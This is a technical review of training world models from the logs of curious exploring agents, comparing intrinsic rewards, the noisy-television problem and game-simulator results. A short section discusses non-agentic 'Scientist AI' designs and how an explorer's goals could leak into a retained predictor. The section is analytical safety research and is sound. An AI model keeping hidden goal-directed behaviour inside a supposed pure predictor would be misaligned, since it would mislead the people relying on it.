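# Keeping only the world model learned by an exploring agent

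## What is kept and what is thrown away?

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next observation from what came before and the action taken. Researchers usually train one as part of an agent, a program that acts in an environment to pursue a goal, and their aim is to build the agent. In a less common design, an agent explores a simulated environment, and the designers train a network on the log of that exploration to serve as the world model. They then delete the agent and deploy only the network.

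### A small building

For example, an agent might explore a simulated building with six rooms off one corridor. The simulator is an ordinary program that stores the position of every wall, door and lamp and computes the result of each move. At every time step the agent receives an observation, which is a small camera image from where it stands, and takes one of four actions: step forward, turn left, turn right, or press whatever is in front of it. A switch on the corridor wall turns the corridor lamp on and off. The agent can enter the storeroom only after picking up a key at the far end of the building.

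A policy is the rule that chooses actions from observations, and it is usually a trained network. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less. If the agent gets one point for entering the storeroom, training should, after enough attempts, produce a policy that fetches the key first. An explorer is a policy that gathers data for training the world model and is not needed afterwards. It may choose actions at random or follow an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the learner's own state, such as its surprise at what just happened. In this field, curiosity usually means following such a reward.

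A world model of the building takes a history and a proposed action and gives a probability for each possible next image. It does not select actions. If the corridor lamp fails one time in ten, a good model gives a probability of 0.9 that the corridor will be lit after the switch is pressed.

### Explore, record, train, delete

The design has four steps.

1. The explorer moves through the building for many episodes.
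2. A program writes every observation and every action to a log, in order.
3. A network learns P(next observation | history, action) from the log.
4. The designers delete the explorer and deploy the network, which from then on is the retained model.

Recording the actions matters as much as recording the images. Video alone can show a lamp coming on but not that anything pressed the switch, so a model trained only on video needs an extra component to guess the actions. Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) dropped that component from their system in *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, because an exploring agent supplies the true button presses and guessing them only adds uncertainty.

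The third step is plain supervised learning. Training lowers the average of −log P(o′ | h, a) over the log, where h is the history at a recorded moment, a is the action taken and o′ is the observation that followed. This penalty is small when the network gave a high probability to what happened. The expression contains no reward or policy. The explorer affects the average because the log contains only the situations and actions its choices led to, each as often as it came up. How often each one occurs is the data's visitation distribution, and the range that occurs at all is its coverage. Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, add that the outcomes in the model's training data must come from the real environment (here, the simulator), because the model has to learn how that environment behaves, whereas a policy can also train on outcomes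 that the model has made up.

Most systems run the first three steps as a loop. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, start from a few random episodes and then repeat a cycle: train the world model and a small set of auxiliary predictors on the log, train the explorer inside the world model to seek out situations where those predictors disagree, and send the explorer into the environment to extend the log. When exploration ends, the algorithm discards the explorer and the auxiliary predictors (the fourth step) in one line of pseudocode, which returns only the log and the world model.

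Savov and colleagues built the closest published match to the whole design. They first trained a model on random play in 200 platform games and adapted it on 50 more. Then they trained an explorer whose only reward was the model's uncertainty about the next image, ran it in a chosen game, recorded its play and trained the model further on the recording. Their stated aim was a better simulator, and they contrast this with earlier work that aimed at a better agent. GameNGen, a neural imitation of the game Doom, also learned from an agent's play. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) uses a simpler arrangement for handheld console games. A random agent plays 10,000 steps from each starting point, and a curiosity-driven agent plays two rounds of 100,000. Every transition from both goes into the training data, so the curious agent's choices outnumber the random ones by twenty to one.

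### The parts, and what happens to them

These systems contain more than an explorer and a predictor. The list below covers the components of Dreamer, a widely used family of agents with learned world models, and the auxiliary predictors that curiosity often requires.

| Part | What it does | Once the explorer is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights (the "actor") | Choose actions | Deleted |
| Value estimates (the "critic") | Estimate how much reward is still to come | Deleted |
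| Reward predictor | Predicts the reward at each step | Not needed, but may survive as an extra output |
| Encoder and decoder | Compress each image into a short code and turn codes back into images | Kept |
| Dynamics model | Predicts the next code from past codes and actions | Kept; the core of the retained model |
| Uncertainty ensemble | Several small predictors whose disagreement marks unfamiliar situations | Deleted, or kept as a warning signal |
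| Recorded data | The log of observations and actions | Often kept |

The actor and the critic are easy to remove cleanly when they are separate networks. The reward predictor is harder because it reads the same internal code as the image decoder, and during training its errors are used to compute corrections (gradients) to the network that produces the code. Deleting the predictor afterwards removes a small output layer but doesn't undo those corrections. In the building, a reward for reaching the storeroom could lead to a code that represents the key in fine detail and the wallpaper hardly at all, and deleting the reward predictor would not change that.

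The size of this effect varies between systems. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tested it in the third version of Dreamer by blocking either the corrections from reward and value prediction or those from image reconstruction. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This suggests that reward plays the smaller part in shaping the code, though the experiment measured task scores, not how much information about reward the code contains.

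In newer designs the policy is part of the predictor. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, in which one large transformer (the type of network behind most language models) first learns to predict video and later also contains the policy and the reward predictor. These attach to "agent tokens", extra slots in the input that carry the current task. The agent tokens receive information from the rest of the sequence but pass none back to it. The paper says this avoids "causal confusion", because the current task should affect predicted futures only through the actions taken. The restriction keeps the agent tokens from directly affecting predictions while the network runs. Training the agent can still change the predictions, because the second phase of training adjusts the shared transformer's weights on video, recorded actions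 and rewards all at once. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, use a similar architecture and likewise let the reward predictor's gradients update the dynamics model, although their encoder and decoder are already fixed by then.

Both systems begin with a phase of pure prediction, before any policy or reward predictor exists, so a designer who wants only the predictor can save the weights at the end of that phase. Those weights still contain whatever the model learned from the data.

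Whether to keep the uncertainty ensemble is debatable. Sekar and colleagues discard theirs, but a measure of where the model is unreliable helps anyone who uses the model later. Hansen and Wang use such measures both to steer data collection and to flag bad predictions at run time.

Deleting the explorer's weights does not fully remove the explorer if its log is kept. Anyone with the log can train a new network to predict the recorded actions from the recorded observations, which produces a fair copy of the explorer. Dreamer 4's policy starts this way, by imitating the actions in a dataset.

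When the explorer is a language model, it can share all of its weights with what is kept, or none. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), the same language model explores and pursues the task. At each step, with a fixed probability, it receives an instruction to try interesting and varied things; otherwise it plays for the goal. Removing the explorer means removing a few lines of text, and the log mixes exploratory with goal-directed behaviour from the start. *One Life to Learn* (2025) also prompts a language model to explore, asking it to trigger as many if-then regularities of an unknown world as it can. A separate stage then proposes laws of that world as program code. The retained model consists of these written rules, so it shares no weights with the explorer, and a reader can inspect it line by line.

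### When the policy is the product

Ordinary model-based reinforcement learning uses nearly all the same parts but keeps a different one, the value function or policy. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the field as methods that use a model, known or learned, and learn a value function or policy that covers the whole environment. A predictor alone doesn't meet the second condition. Models and policies are so closely associated that *DreamerNav*, a paper on robot navigation in indoor spaces much like the building above, treats "world model" and "model-based reinforcement learning" as synonyms for simplicity.

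The model is useful in that field because, once it imitates the environment well enough, a policy can practise inside it on imagined sequences of events and needs far fewer real trials. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) names this sample efficiency as the practical merit of world models for policy learning. Saving trials matters even more in robotics, where physical trials are slow and costly. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) sorts the uses of a learned simulator into training policies and evaluating them. The third Dreamer uses imagined futures only during training. When it acts, its policy picks each action directly from the model's summary of the present, without looking ahead.

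Sekar and colleagues show both arrangements in one paper. Their exploration algorithm returns a world model and no policy. Their second algorithm takes that model, adds a reward function for a task such as walking or flipping, trains a new policy in imagination and returns the policy. The usual reason for discarding the explorer is reuse, since a model that isn't specific to one task can be used for many. Latyshev and Panov give the same reason for keeping exploration separate: adding a task's reward to the explorer's reward biases the model toward that task, so the model needs further training for others. The design treated here differs mainly in that it uses the world model as a predictor and trains no second policy inside it.

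The division of labour goes back at least to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which split an agent into a vision module, a memory module that predicts the next visual code, and a controller that acts. For a car-racing game, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving, trained the vision and memory modules on them, and only then trained the controller. The controller was the only part trained using the reward, and it had 867 parameters, about one in 5,500 of the total. Deleting it would have left no trace of it in the other two modules, because they were finished before its training began.

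The model was clean in this way because it predicted only images and was trained on random exploration. Ha and Schmidhuber relaxed both conditions. In their next experiment, a Doom scenario in which the agent must dodge fireballs, the memory module also predicted whether the agent would die in the next frame. The reward was survival time, so the model now contained something close to a reward predictor. Random exploration, meanwhile, is enough only in easy worlds. A random walker in the building will rarely pick up the key and then carry it to the storeroom, so the model will have almost no data on what lies behind the door. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) calls training on random trajectories highly sample-inefficient for this kind of reason. For harder environments, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the controller explores and the model learns to predict the controller's next action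 along with the next image. They expected the model to absorb skills such as walking from the controller, and saw this as an advantage because the controller could then concentrate on higher-level skills. It is the main concern for anyone who wants to delete the controller and keep only the model, because the model would retain some of the controller's skills.

### Why the design attracts people concerned with safety

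Learning about cause and effect seems to require action. Someone watching footage of the building would see that the corridor lamp is on whenever people are about, but could not tell whether the switch or a timer controls it. Pressing the switch at odd hours would settle this. Yet many of the dangers that worry safety researchers come from systems that pursue goals in the world. A predictor that has already learned what the switch does can give probabilities to a person who decides, without pressing anything itself. The four-step design appears to combine the causal knowledge gained by acting with the safety of a system that only predicts. The agent acts only in a simulator, where it can do little harm while half-trained, and only the predictor is released. The design therefore appeals to advocates of non-agentic AI, including proponents of a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations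 and take no actions of its own. Whether it delivers both benefits depends on two questions that are easily confused.

One question is whether the explorer's choice of data distorted the retained model, so that its probabilities for a given history and action differ from the simulator's. Hansen and Wang found that the errors of such models concentrate where training data is sparse. They describe a model that, given an unfamiliar maze, put the agent and the goal in the right places but generated the walls of a different maze from its training set. This kind of error can occur even if nothing agent-like survives in the model. For example, a purely random explorer that never opened the storeroom would produce a model that predicts the storeroom's contents without any data on them.

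The other question is whether any of the agent's habits, goals, or ability to search over actions for a preferred outcome remains. A leak is any route by which these affect the retained model's predictions. Leaks do not always show up as errors on the log, since a model that has learned to predict both the building's behaviour and the explorer's may be accurate throughout. But when a user specifies only the first of several actions, that model may still predict what would happen if the explorer chose the rest.

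## How does a curious explorer choose what to try?

Reinforcement learning trains a curious explorer like any other policy, so what the explorer tries depends on its intrinsic reward. Latyshev and Panov sort intrinsic rewards by what each one measures: the model's current error or uncertainty, how much the model has just learned, or some structural property of the environment. Four rewards from the first two groups matter most for training a world model.

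### Four intrinsic rewards

In the formulas below, f(h, a) is the model's prediction after history h and action a, and o′ is the observation that follows.

The simplest reward is prediction error:

r = ‖f(h, a) − o′‖

One curiosity reward is the world model's prediction error, which leads the explorer to gather data on whatever the model predicts badly, for whatever reason. *Curiosity-Critic* traces this reward to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Later variants measure the error in learned features instead of raw pixels. One of them, inverse-dynamics curiosity, uses features that capture what the agent can control and tend to omit the rest. Random network distillation doesn't use the world model in the reward. Instead, a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a fixed random network, and its error is the reward. The error is high on inputs unlike those the small network has trained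 on, so it works roughly like a reward based on visit counts.

The second reward is disagreement. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train K predictors that differ in their starting weights and in the random sample of the log each one learns from. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(h, a) − f̄(h, a)‖²

where f̄ is the average prediction. In well-explored places the predictors have converged on similar answers, and in new places they have not, so the explorer gathers data on unfamiliar situations. The formula does not contain o′, which means that a program can compute the reward for an action before anyone takes it.

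Expected information gain treats the correct parameters of the model, w, as unknown and measures how much the next observation would reveal about them on average:

I(o′; w | h, a) = H(o′ | h, a) − H(o′ | w, h, a)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next observation. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the parameters were known, which is irreducible (aleatoric) because it comes from randomness in the environment. The difference is the reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, which more data would remove. An ideal explorer with this reward gathers only data the model can learn from. The explorer from Savov and colleagues maximizes only the first term, the entropy of the prediction. Computing the difference exactly would mean averaging over every plausible setting of a network's weights, so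 practical systems approximate it.

Learning progress is the drop in error that a training update brings:

r = e_before(h, a) − e_after(h, a)

A curious explorer can be rewarded for improvement in its world model, so that it gathers data on whatever the model is currently getting better at. To compute this reward, Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network to predict the average error the previous version of the model would have made, then subtract the current model's error. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

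### Plan2Explore, step by step

In Plan2Explore, a system by Sekar and colleagues, the explorer looks for disagreement inside the world model. An encoder turns each camera image into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, and a dynamics model predicts how an action will change a compact internal state. Predicting this state without generating the image takes little computation, so the system can simulate thousands of futures in parallel.

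Alongside the dynamics model, the explorer uses five small networks that each predict the embedding of the next image from the internal state and an action. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions, scaled up by a constant. While the policy trains in imagination, it chooses actions starting from states in the log, the dynamics model predicts where they lead, and the five networks' predictions determine the reward at each step. Once the explorer has gathered real data in a place and the model has trained on it, the five networks' predictions there become similar, the reward falls, and the explorer goes elsewhere.

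Sekar and colleagues derive the variance from expected information gain. They treat each of the five networks as predicting a bell curve of the same fixed width. The irreducible term is then a constant, so maximizing the gain means maximizing the total entropy, which is greatest when the five centres lie far apart. That entropy has no convenient formula, so they use the variance of the centres instead. Because the width is fixed, the reward reflects what the model could learn about the average outcome but not about the spread.

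Scoring imagined futures also solves a timing problem. An error-seeking explorer that enters the storeroom gets its reward only after it arrives, when the storeroom is already in the log and no longer new. Training still pushes the policy to go back. A Plan2Explore agent can head for the storeroom because it expects its predictors to disagree there. To test how much this helps, Sekar and colleagues built a version that could plan no more than one step beyond the logged data, then trained task policies inside the resulting models. On a simulated running cheetah, the full system scored 784 and the restricted version scored 9. On a hopping robot, the scores were 433 and 41.

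Plan2Explore scored an average of 564 across 20 control tasks, compared with 489 for error-based curiosity and 342 for random data collection. An agent that received task rewards throughout scored 695. However, random data did better than Plan2Explore on all three tasks that involve turning an object with a finger. More recently, *InDRiVE* (2025) applies the same method, latent disagreement, to driving. It blocks the ensemble's gradients from reaching the world model, so that the ensemble used to compute the reward does not directly shape the model's internal representation.

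### The noisy television

Suppose one wall of the building holds a television showing static. No model can predict the next frame, so the prediction error there never falls, and an explorer that seeks error will stay indefinitely and fill the log with static. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem emerged soon after the original proposal, and learning progress was the first remedy.

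*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. It tried two kinds of error-based curiosity. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes came to reach the maze's goal consistently. The channel-changing action matters because features that capture only what the agent can control should filter out ordinary static, but not static that the agent can influence with a remote control.

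The same study points out that the trap can arise without true randomness if the learning algorithm is weak, the model class is too limited for the environment, or information is missing. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics, but their movements are so hard to predict that a robot that seeks out prediction errors could play with them forever.

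An explorer rewarded for disagreement among its predictors, rather than for prediction error, avoids getting stuck on noise. After seeing enough static, each predictor learns to predict the average frame. That average differs from every actual frame, so the error stays high, but the disagreement fades because the predictors all make nearly the same prediction.

### Two rooms with numbers

Suppose two of the building's rooms have ten buttons each, and every button has its own lamp. In the study, five buttons always light their lamps and five never do. In the static room, every press has a 50% chance of lighting the lamp. The explorer has 1,000 presses, always picks the button with the highest expected reward, and breaks ties at random. Moving between rooms carries no penalty. For each button, the model stores a predicted chance that the lamp will light. This prediction starts at 0.5 and after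 each press moves halfway toward the result, which is 1 for lit and 0 for dark.

If the reward is prediction error, every button gives a reward of 0.5 at first. A study button's reward falls to 0.25 after one press and 0.125 after two. A static button's reward stays at 0.5 on average, because if the model's prediction is p, the error is 1 − p half the time and p the other half. The explorer presses each study button once and makes its other 990 presses in the static room.

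The result of rewarding learning progress depends on how one measures it. The easier way is to compare the model's errors on the same outcome before and after the update. Because the update moves the model halfway toward that outcome, the error halves even for a coin flip. Static buttons therefore yield an average progress of 0.25 forever, and the split is again 10 to 990. If one instead measures the average error over possible outcomes, a static button scores 0.5 both before and after the update, so its progress is zero and nearly all the presses go to the study.

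To measure disagreement, the explorer uses five copies of the model that start from five different numbers, the same five for every button. At each press, all the copies move halfway toward the same result, so the gap between any two of them halves and their variance falls to a quarter of its previous value, whatever the lamp does. The explorer therefore presses all twenty buttons equally often. If each copy instead trained on its own random sample of the log, as in Pathak and colleagues' method, the copies would disagree for longer about the coin flips, and more than half of the presses would go to the static room.

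Information gain requires a learner with explicit hypotheses. Suppose the learner gives equal odds to three hypotheses about a button, which are that it always lights its lamp, never does, or flips a coin. Before the first press, the total uncertainty about the result is 1 bit, of which a third of a bit is irreducible, so the expected information gain is 0.67 bits. Once a button has produced both results, the learner is certain that it flips a coin, and further presses provide no information. Seeing both results takes three presses on average, or about 30 for the whole static room.

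| Reward | Study button, presses 1, 2 and 3 | Static button | Presses in study / static room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.5 every time | 10 / 990 |
| Progress on the same outcome | 0.25, 0.125, 0.06 | 0.25 every time | 10 / 990 |
| Progress in average error | 0.25, 0.125, 0.06 | 0 | nearly 1,000 / a few |
| Disagreement (first press = 1) | 1, 0.25, 0.06 | 1, 0.25, 0.06 | 500 / 500 |
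| Information gain, in bits | 0.67, 0.32, 0.27 | 0.67 at first, 0 once it has given both results | about 970 / 30 |

A real building has more than two rooms, so it also matters whether a reward fades. After 50 presses of every button, the disagreement reward is practically zero in both rooms. An explorer seeking disagreement would then move on to the rest of the building, while the error-seeking explorer would never leave.

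### Separating noise from ignorance

*Curiosity-Critic* tests almost the same two rooms on a larger scale, in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows new random pixels on every visit. The reward is the model's current error minus an estimate of the error that would remain after unlimited training.

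The derivation starts from the amount by which each training update reduces the model's error on everything the explorer has visited so far. When these reductions are summed over a whole run without discounting, the intermediate errors cancel, and each visit contributes only its error at the time minus its error at the end of training. The final error is unknown during the run, so a small second network, the critic, learns to predict it from the errors that remain just after each update. The critic only has to learn how hard a cell is to predict, which is easier than learning what the cell shows. Its estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value after 400 of the 35,000 steps.

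The table gives averages over five runs. The middle column covers the last 5,000 steps, and the error is the model's error on the learnable cells.

| Explorer's reward | Time in learnable half | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | about 0% | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| Progress on the same outcome | 32.2% | 2.94 |
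| None (random moves) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation on the position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Error minus a lookup-table critic | 32.0% | 1.91 |
| Error minus a neural critic | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 95.3% | 1.74 |

Several forms of curiosity did worse than no curiosity. Same-outcome progress, which fails in the two-room example, also did worse than random moves here, though by less. The first two columns of numbers show that more time among the learnable cells didn't always mean a more accurate model. The count-based explorer spent more time there than the random one, yet its model's error was more than twice as large. *Curiosity-Critic* attributes this to time wasted on noisy cells, but its own visit figures hardly support that explanation. The lookup-table critic nearly matched the best result with only 32% of its late steps in the learnable half.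 Which cells the explorer visited, and when, must have mattered as well as the overall share of time it spent in that half.

The experiment is also small. The grid has no walls, so a random walker easily reaches the learnable half, and the comparison did not include an ensemble method. The critic has another limitation, which affects the retained model. Its baseline includes any error that this particular network could never remove, whether because of randomness or because the network is too small. An explorer with this reward will therefore neglect parts of the world that are regular but too hard for the network to learn, just as it neglects static.

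Hou and colleagues compared their learning-progress reward with ensemble disagreement and inverse-dynamics curiosity in a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each explorer visited, first normally and then with an added action that replaced the observation with random numbers. Disagreement covered 91% without this noise and 61% with it, learning progress 77% and 67%, and inverse-dynamics curiosity 91% and 13%. Learning progress was least affected by the noise but covered less than disagreement without it.

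### Counting each discovery once

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, address a different weakness of Plan2Explore, which scores every step of an imagined path separately. A 15-step path that hovers around one uncertain corridor junction collects the full reward at each step, although the later steps would teach the model little that the first had not. Information gain over a whole path has no such double counting, because each step's gain is conditional on the steps before it. Their reward, conditional information gain, approximates this:

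r_t = log(D_t + N − R_t)

D_t is the ensemble's disagreement at step t, as in Plan2Explore. N is a noise level that the method estimates from the model's errors on its training data. R_t is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps on the same path already account for. The method finds R_t by comparing how the ensemble's members deviate from their average at different steps. If the pattern of deviations at the junction is the same at step 4 as at step 3, most of the reward for step 4 disappears.

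Joseph and colleagues tested the reward on twelve tasks in grid mazes and simulated robotics, five of them with a noisy television that the agent's actions could trigger. All the methods used the same world-model system. In a maze of connected rooms, their explorer completed about ten times as many episodes as Plan2Explore. In the noisy mazes, only these two methods kept succeeding, while success with prediction error, random network distillation and a reward for varied states fell to nearly zero. But in one noise-free maze the varied-states reward succeeded about twice as often as the new reward, and Plan2Explore was faster on an easy manipulation task.

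The distractor can still hurt ensemble methods, which Joseph and colleagues call immune to it "by construction". Plan2Explore lost coverage in their own noisy ant maze, and the hill-climbing results of Hou and colleagues show a larger loss. Disagreement over noise does fade, but only after the explorer has used some of its data on it. Their experiments also measure successes and coverage, not the accuracy of the world model's predictions, so they are more direct evidence about exploration than about the model that is kept.

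### Curiosity, control and danger

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares curiosity with empowerment, a reward from the structural group. Empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow, maximized over ways of choosing the actions. It is high where the agent has many options with reliable results. The paper's grid world contains lava, which ends the episode, and ice, on which the agent slips at random. One agent kept a table of transition counts, and another used DreamerV3.

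With the table, the information-gain explorer discovered the most states but died often, because it kept returning to the ice and sliding into the lava. The empowerment explorer stayed in its starting state and never died. An explorer that used the sum of the two rewards saw most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had recognized the ice as uncontrollable.

The Dreamer agent rewarded for information gain did well in predictable worlds but fixated on walls that moved at random. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that information gain often confuses reducible with irreducible uncertainty in practice. Their approximation probably explains much of this confusion. For Dreamer, they computed how far a new observation shifted the model's estimate of the current state rather than its parameters. A randomly moving wall shifts that estimate every time it moves, so the reward behaves like a prediction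 error. A novelty reward failed because the learned internal code kept changing slightly, and the explorer earned reward for these changes without going anywhere new. A reward's name is therefore a poor guide to the data the explorer will gather, since the approximation used to compute the reward can matter more than its formula.

### Every intrinsic reward is a goal

Researchers often describe curious exploration as task-free, and it is free of any task that a user set. The explorer still pursues a goal. Leaving discounting aside, a policy's expected total reward is

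J(π) = Σ d_π(h, a) · r(h, a)

where d_π is the visitation distribution of policy π. Training pushes the policy toward a distribution that puts as much weight as possible where the reward is high. A Plan2Explore agent in the building might carry the key the whole length of the corridor because it expects disagreement behind the storeroom door. That is goal-directed behaviour in the ordinary sense, although the thing it seeks is information.

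Agents with different exploration goals collect different data from the same world. Mantiuk and colleagues found that empowerment explorers in predictable grids kept to open floor, far from walls and lava, while information-gain explorers in random grids stayed near the start. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) maps where a simulated ant went when its task was to walk from the centre of an arena to one corner. An agent that was returned to the centre after each episode stayed mostly between the two points, while an agent that explored for ensemble variance, without such resets, covered the whole arena almost evenly. Yang and colleagues regard this as over-exploration because most of the arena was irrelevant to the task, but it could be an advantage for someone who wants a general predictor.

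Task rewards further narrow the range of data an agent collects. Sekar and colleagues trained an agent to make the cheetah run forward, then used its data to learn other movements. The policies for running backward and flipping did no better than policies learned from random data.

The intrinsic reward also changes during training, because the model it depends on keeps improving. The finished log is therefore a mixture of the visitation distributions of many successive explorers, each rewarded for seeking out what the model had not yet learned at the time. For a given environment, network and training schedule, the choice of reward determines the proportions of that mixture. These proportions remain in the log after the designers delete the explorer. Their effect on the fitted model depends on whether the network can represent the true dynamics and on what the log leaves out.

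## How good are the models that exploring agents have produced?

Most of the evidence comes from video games. Researchers train one model on an agent's play and another on random play, then compare both models' predictions with the real game. The model trained on the agent's play is usually better, but by how much depends on whose play the researchers test on and how they score the predicted images.

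### A neural copy of Doom

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, built GameNGen, a network that generates the game Doom frame by frame in response to a player's key presses. They first trained an agent with reinforcement learning for 50 million steps and recorded its play throughout, from its first random moves to its best games. They wanted play that resembled a human's, or at least covered a variety of situations. The agent earned 1,000 points for killing an enemy, 500 for finding a secret and 100 for picking up an item, and lost 5,000 for dying. It also earned a bonus for entering a new area, which encouraged exploration, but this was still a task reward and not an intrinsic one.

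The second stage used 70 million examples from these recordings to train a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Valevski and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, and replaced its text input with the agent's actions. The network receives the last 64 frames and actions, a little over three seconds of play, and generates the next frame. Without a correction, small flaws accumulate when the network runs on its own output, and the picture soon degrades. Valevski and colleagues therefore added noise to the past frames during training so that the network learned to correct flawed input.

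The finished simulator ran at 20 frames per second on a single AI chip, without the agent. Ten people watched short clips of the real game and the simulation side by side, and picked the real game 58% to 60% of the time. When the clips came after five to ten minutes of simulated play, they picked it 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the simulation's weaknesses, could often tell the two apart within seconds.

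For a finer measure they used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can have, usually 255, and MSE is the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones. The result is in decibels (dB), and higher is better. A gain of 3 dB halves the squared error. At 25 dB a typical pixel is off by about 14 levels out of 255, and at 19 dB by about 29. GameNGen's next-frame predictions averaged 29.4 dB on held-out recordings of the agent's play, similar to the score of a heavily compressed JPEG photograph.

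PSNR weights all pixels equally, regardless of their importance in the game. Suppose the model leaves out a distant enemy that fills a square of 20 by 20 pixels, making each of those pixels wrong by 100 levels, but gets the rest of the 320-by-240 image exactly right. The frame would score 31 dB, which is above the model's average. A model that turns the player slightly too fast soon puts every wall in the wrong place and scores badly, even if it has otherwise learned how the game works. Valevski and colleagues observed this kind of drift in their longer simulations.

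To measure what the agent contributed, they trained a second model on play from a policy that chose every action uniformly at random. They tested both models on 2,048 recordings of human play. When predicting a single next frame, the model trained on the agent's data scored 25.06 dB and the model trained on random data scored 24.42 dB, which means the first model's squared error was roughly 14% lower. After three seconds of running on their own output, the models scored 19.02 and 16.84 dB, and the first model's squared error was roughly 39% lower. The single-frame test is easier because the network can copy most of the next frame from the real frames it has just received.

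They also sorted 456 of the test examples by how far the player was from the start of the level, and scored each model after three seconds.

| Distance from the start | Agent's data (dB) | Random data (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Near ("easy") | 20.94 | 20.20 |
| Middle ("medium") | 20.21 | 16.50 |
| Far ("hard") | 17.51 | 15.39 |

Differences in coverage should produce this pattern. Both policies saw plenty of the area near the start, and the difference there is within the margin of error. The random policy seldom reached the middle distance, where the agent's data more than halved the squared error. The agent's advantage in the far group, which Valevski and colleagues call slight, is 2.1 dB, nearly three times its advantage near the start. They sorted the examples by hand after noticing, while playing, that the two models differed most in certain areas, so the table is more useful as an illustration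 of the pattern than as a test of it.

More training data improved events more than scenery. A model trained on only one million examples rendered new viewpoints well, but players could not kill monsters in it. Even the full model made errors in places the agent never explored. It can also generate an enemy because the player keeps firing, an error that gaps in the agent's exploration don't explain.

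### The test can decide the winner

Valevski and colleagues tested on human play, which came from neither of the policies they compared. In *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024), Kazemi, Savov and colleagues tested on play from both of the policies they compared, and the result depended on which policy's play they used. They trained a model on 88,000 episodes of random play in CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. They then made a second model by training the first further on 10,000 episodes from an agent that had learned to pursue the game's reward.

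| Training data | Tested on random play (dB) | Tested on the trained agent's play (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 33.41 | 31.66 |
| Random play, then the agent's play | 32.09 | 34.44 |

By PSNR, each model did better on the kind of play it had trained on most recently. The first model would have the higher average if random play made up more than about two thirds of the test data. But two other measures of image quality favoured the second model on both tests. The second model also had extra training, which makes its lower PSNR on random play more notable, because it had already learned from random play and apparently forgot some of it.

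A model could also score well on images while ignoring the player. In the building from earlier, most of the picture stays the same from one moment to the next, so a model that never lets the switch affect the lamp would still get most pixels right. To detect this, Kazemi and colleagues used a controllability measure called ΔPSNR:

ΔPSNR = PSNR(x, x̂) − PSNR(x, x̂′)

Here x is the real frame, x̂ is the model's prediction given the actions the player took, and x̂′ is its prediction given random actions. The usual comparison is four frames ahead. A model that ignores actions makes the same prediction both times and scores about zero. On the trained agent's play, the model trained only on random data scored 0.70 dB, and the model trained with the agent's data scored 1.89 dB.

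Kazemi and colleagues' explorer pursued the game's reward, while Savov and colleagues, whose later system is called AutoExplore, used an explorer that seeks entropy. Their model represents an image as a grid of tokens, each chosen from 1,024 possible codes, and the explorer's reward is based on the entropy of the model's prediction for each token. Most tokens depict a static background that the model predicts confidently, so the reward averages the entropy of only the most uncertain quarter of tokens.

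Early in training, the explorer learned to jump on the spot. Later it learned to run to the right, clear obstacles and deal with enemies, because new scenery is hard to predict. In the game *Smurfs*, it sometimes stood waiting for an enemy to attack, because the character then vanished and the camera moved, which apparently raised the model's uncertainty.

In three games, Savov and colleagues further trained copies of the same pretrained model on either random play or the explorer's play. For each test clip, the models received two frames and all the actions, then predicted the next ten frames.

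| Game | PSNR before | PSNR, random play | PSNR, exploration | ΔPSNR, random play | ΔPSNR, exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adventure Island II* | 26.32 | 27.04 | 30.60 | 1.19 | 1.47 |
| *Super Mario Bros* | 34.24 | 34.54 | 36.13 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| *Smurfs* | 21.47 | 21.83 | 27.45 | 0.65 | 1.55 |

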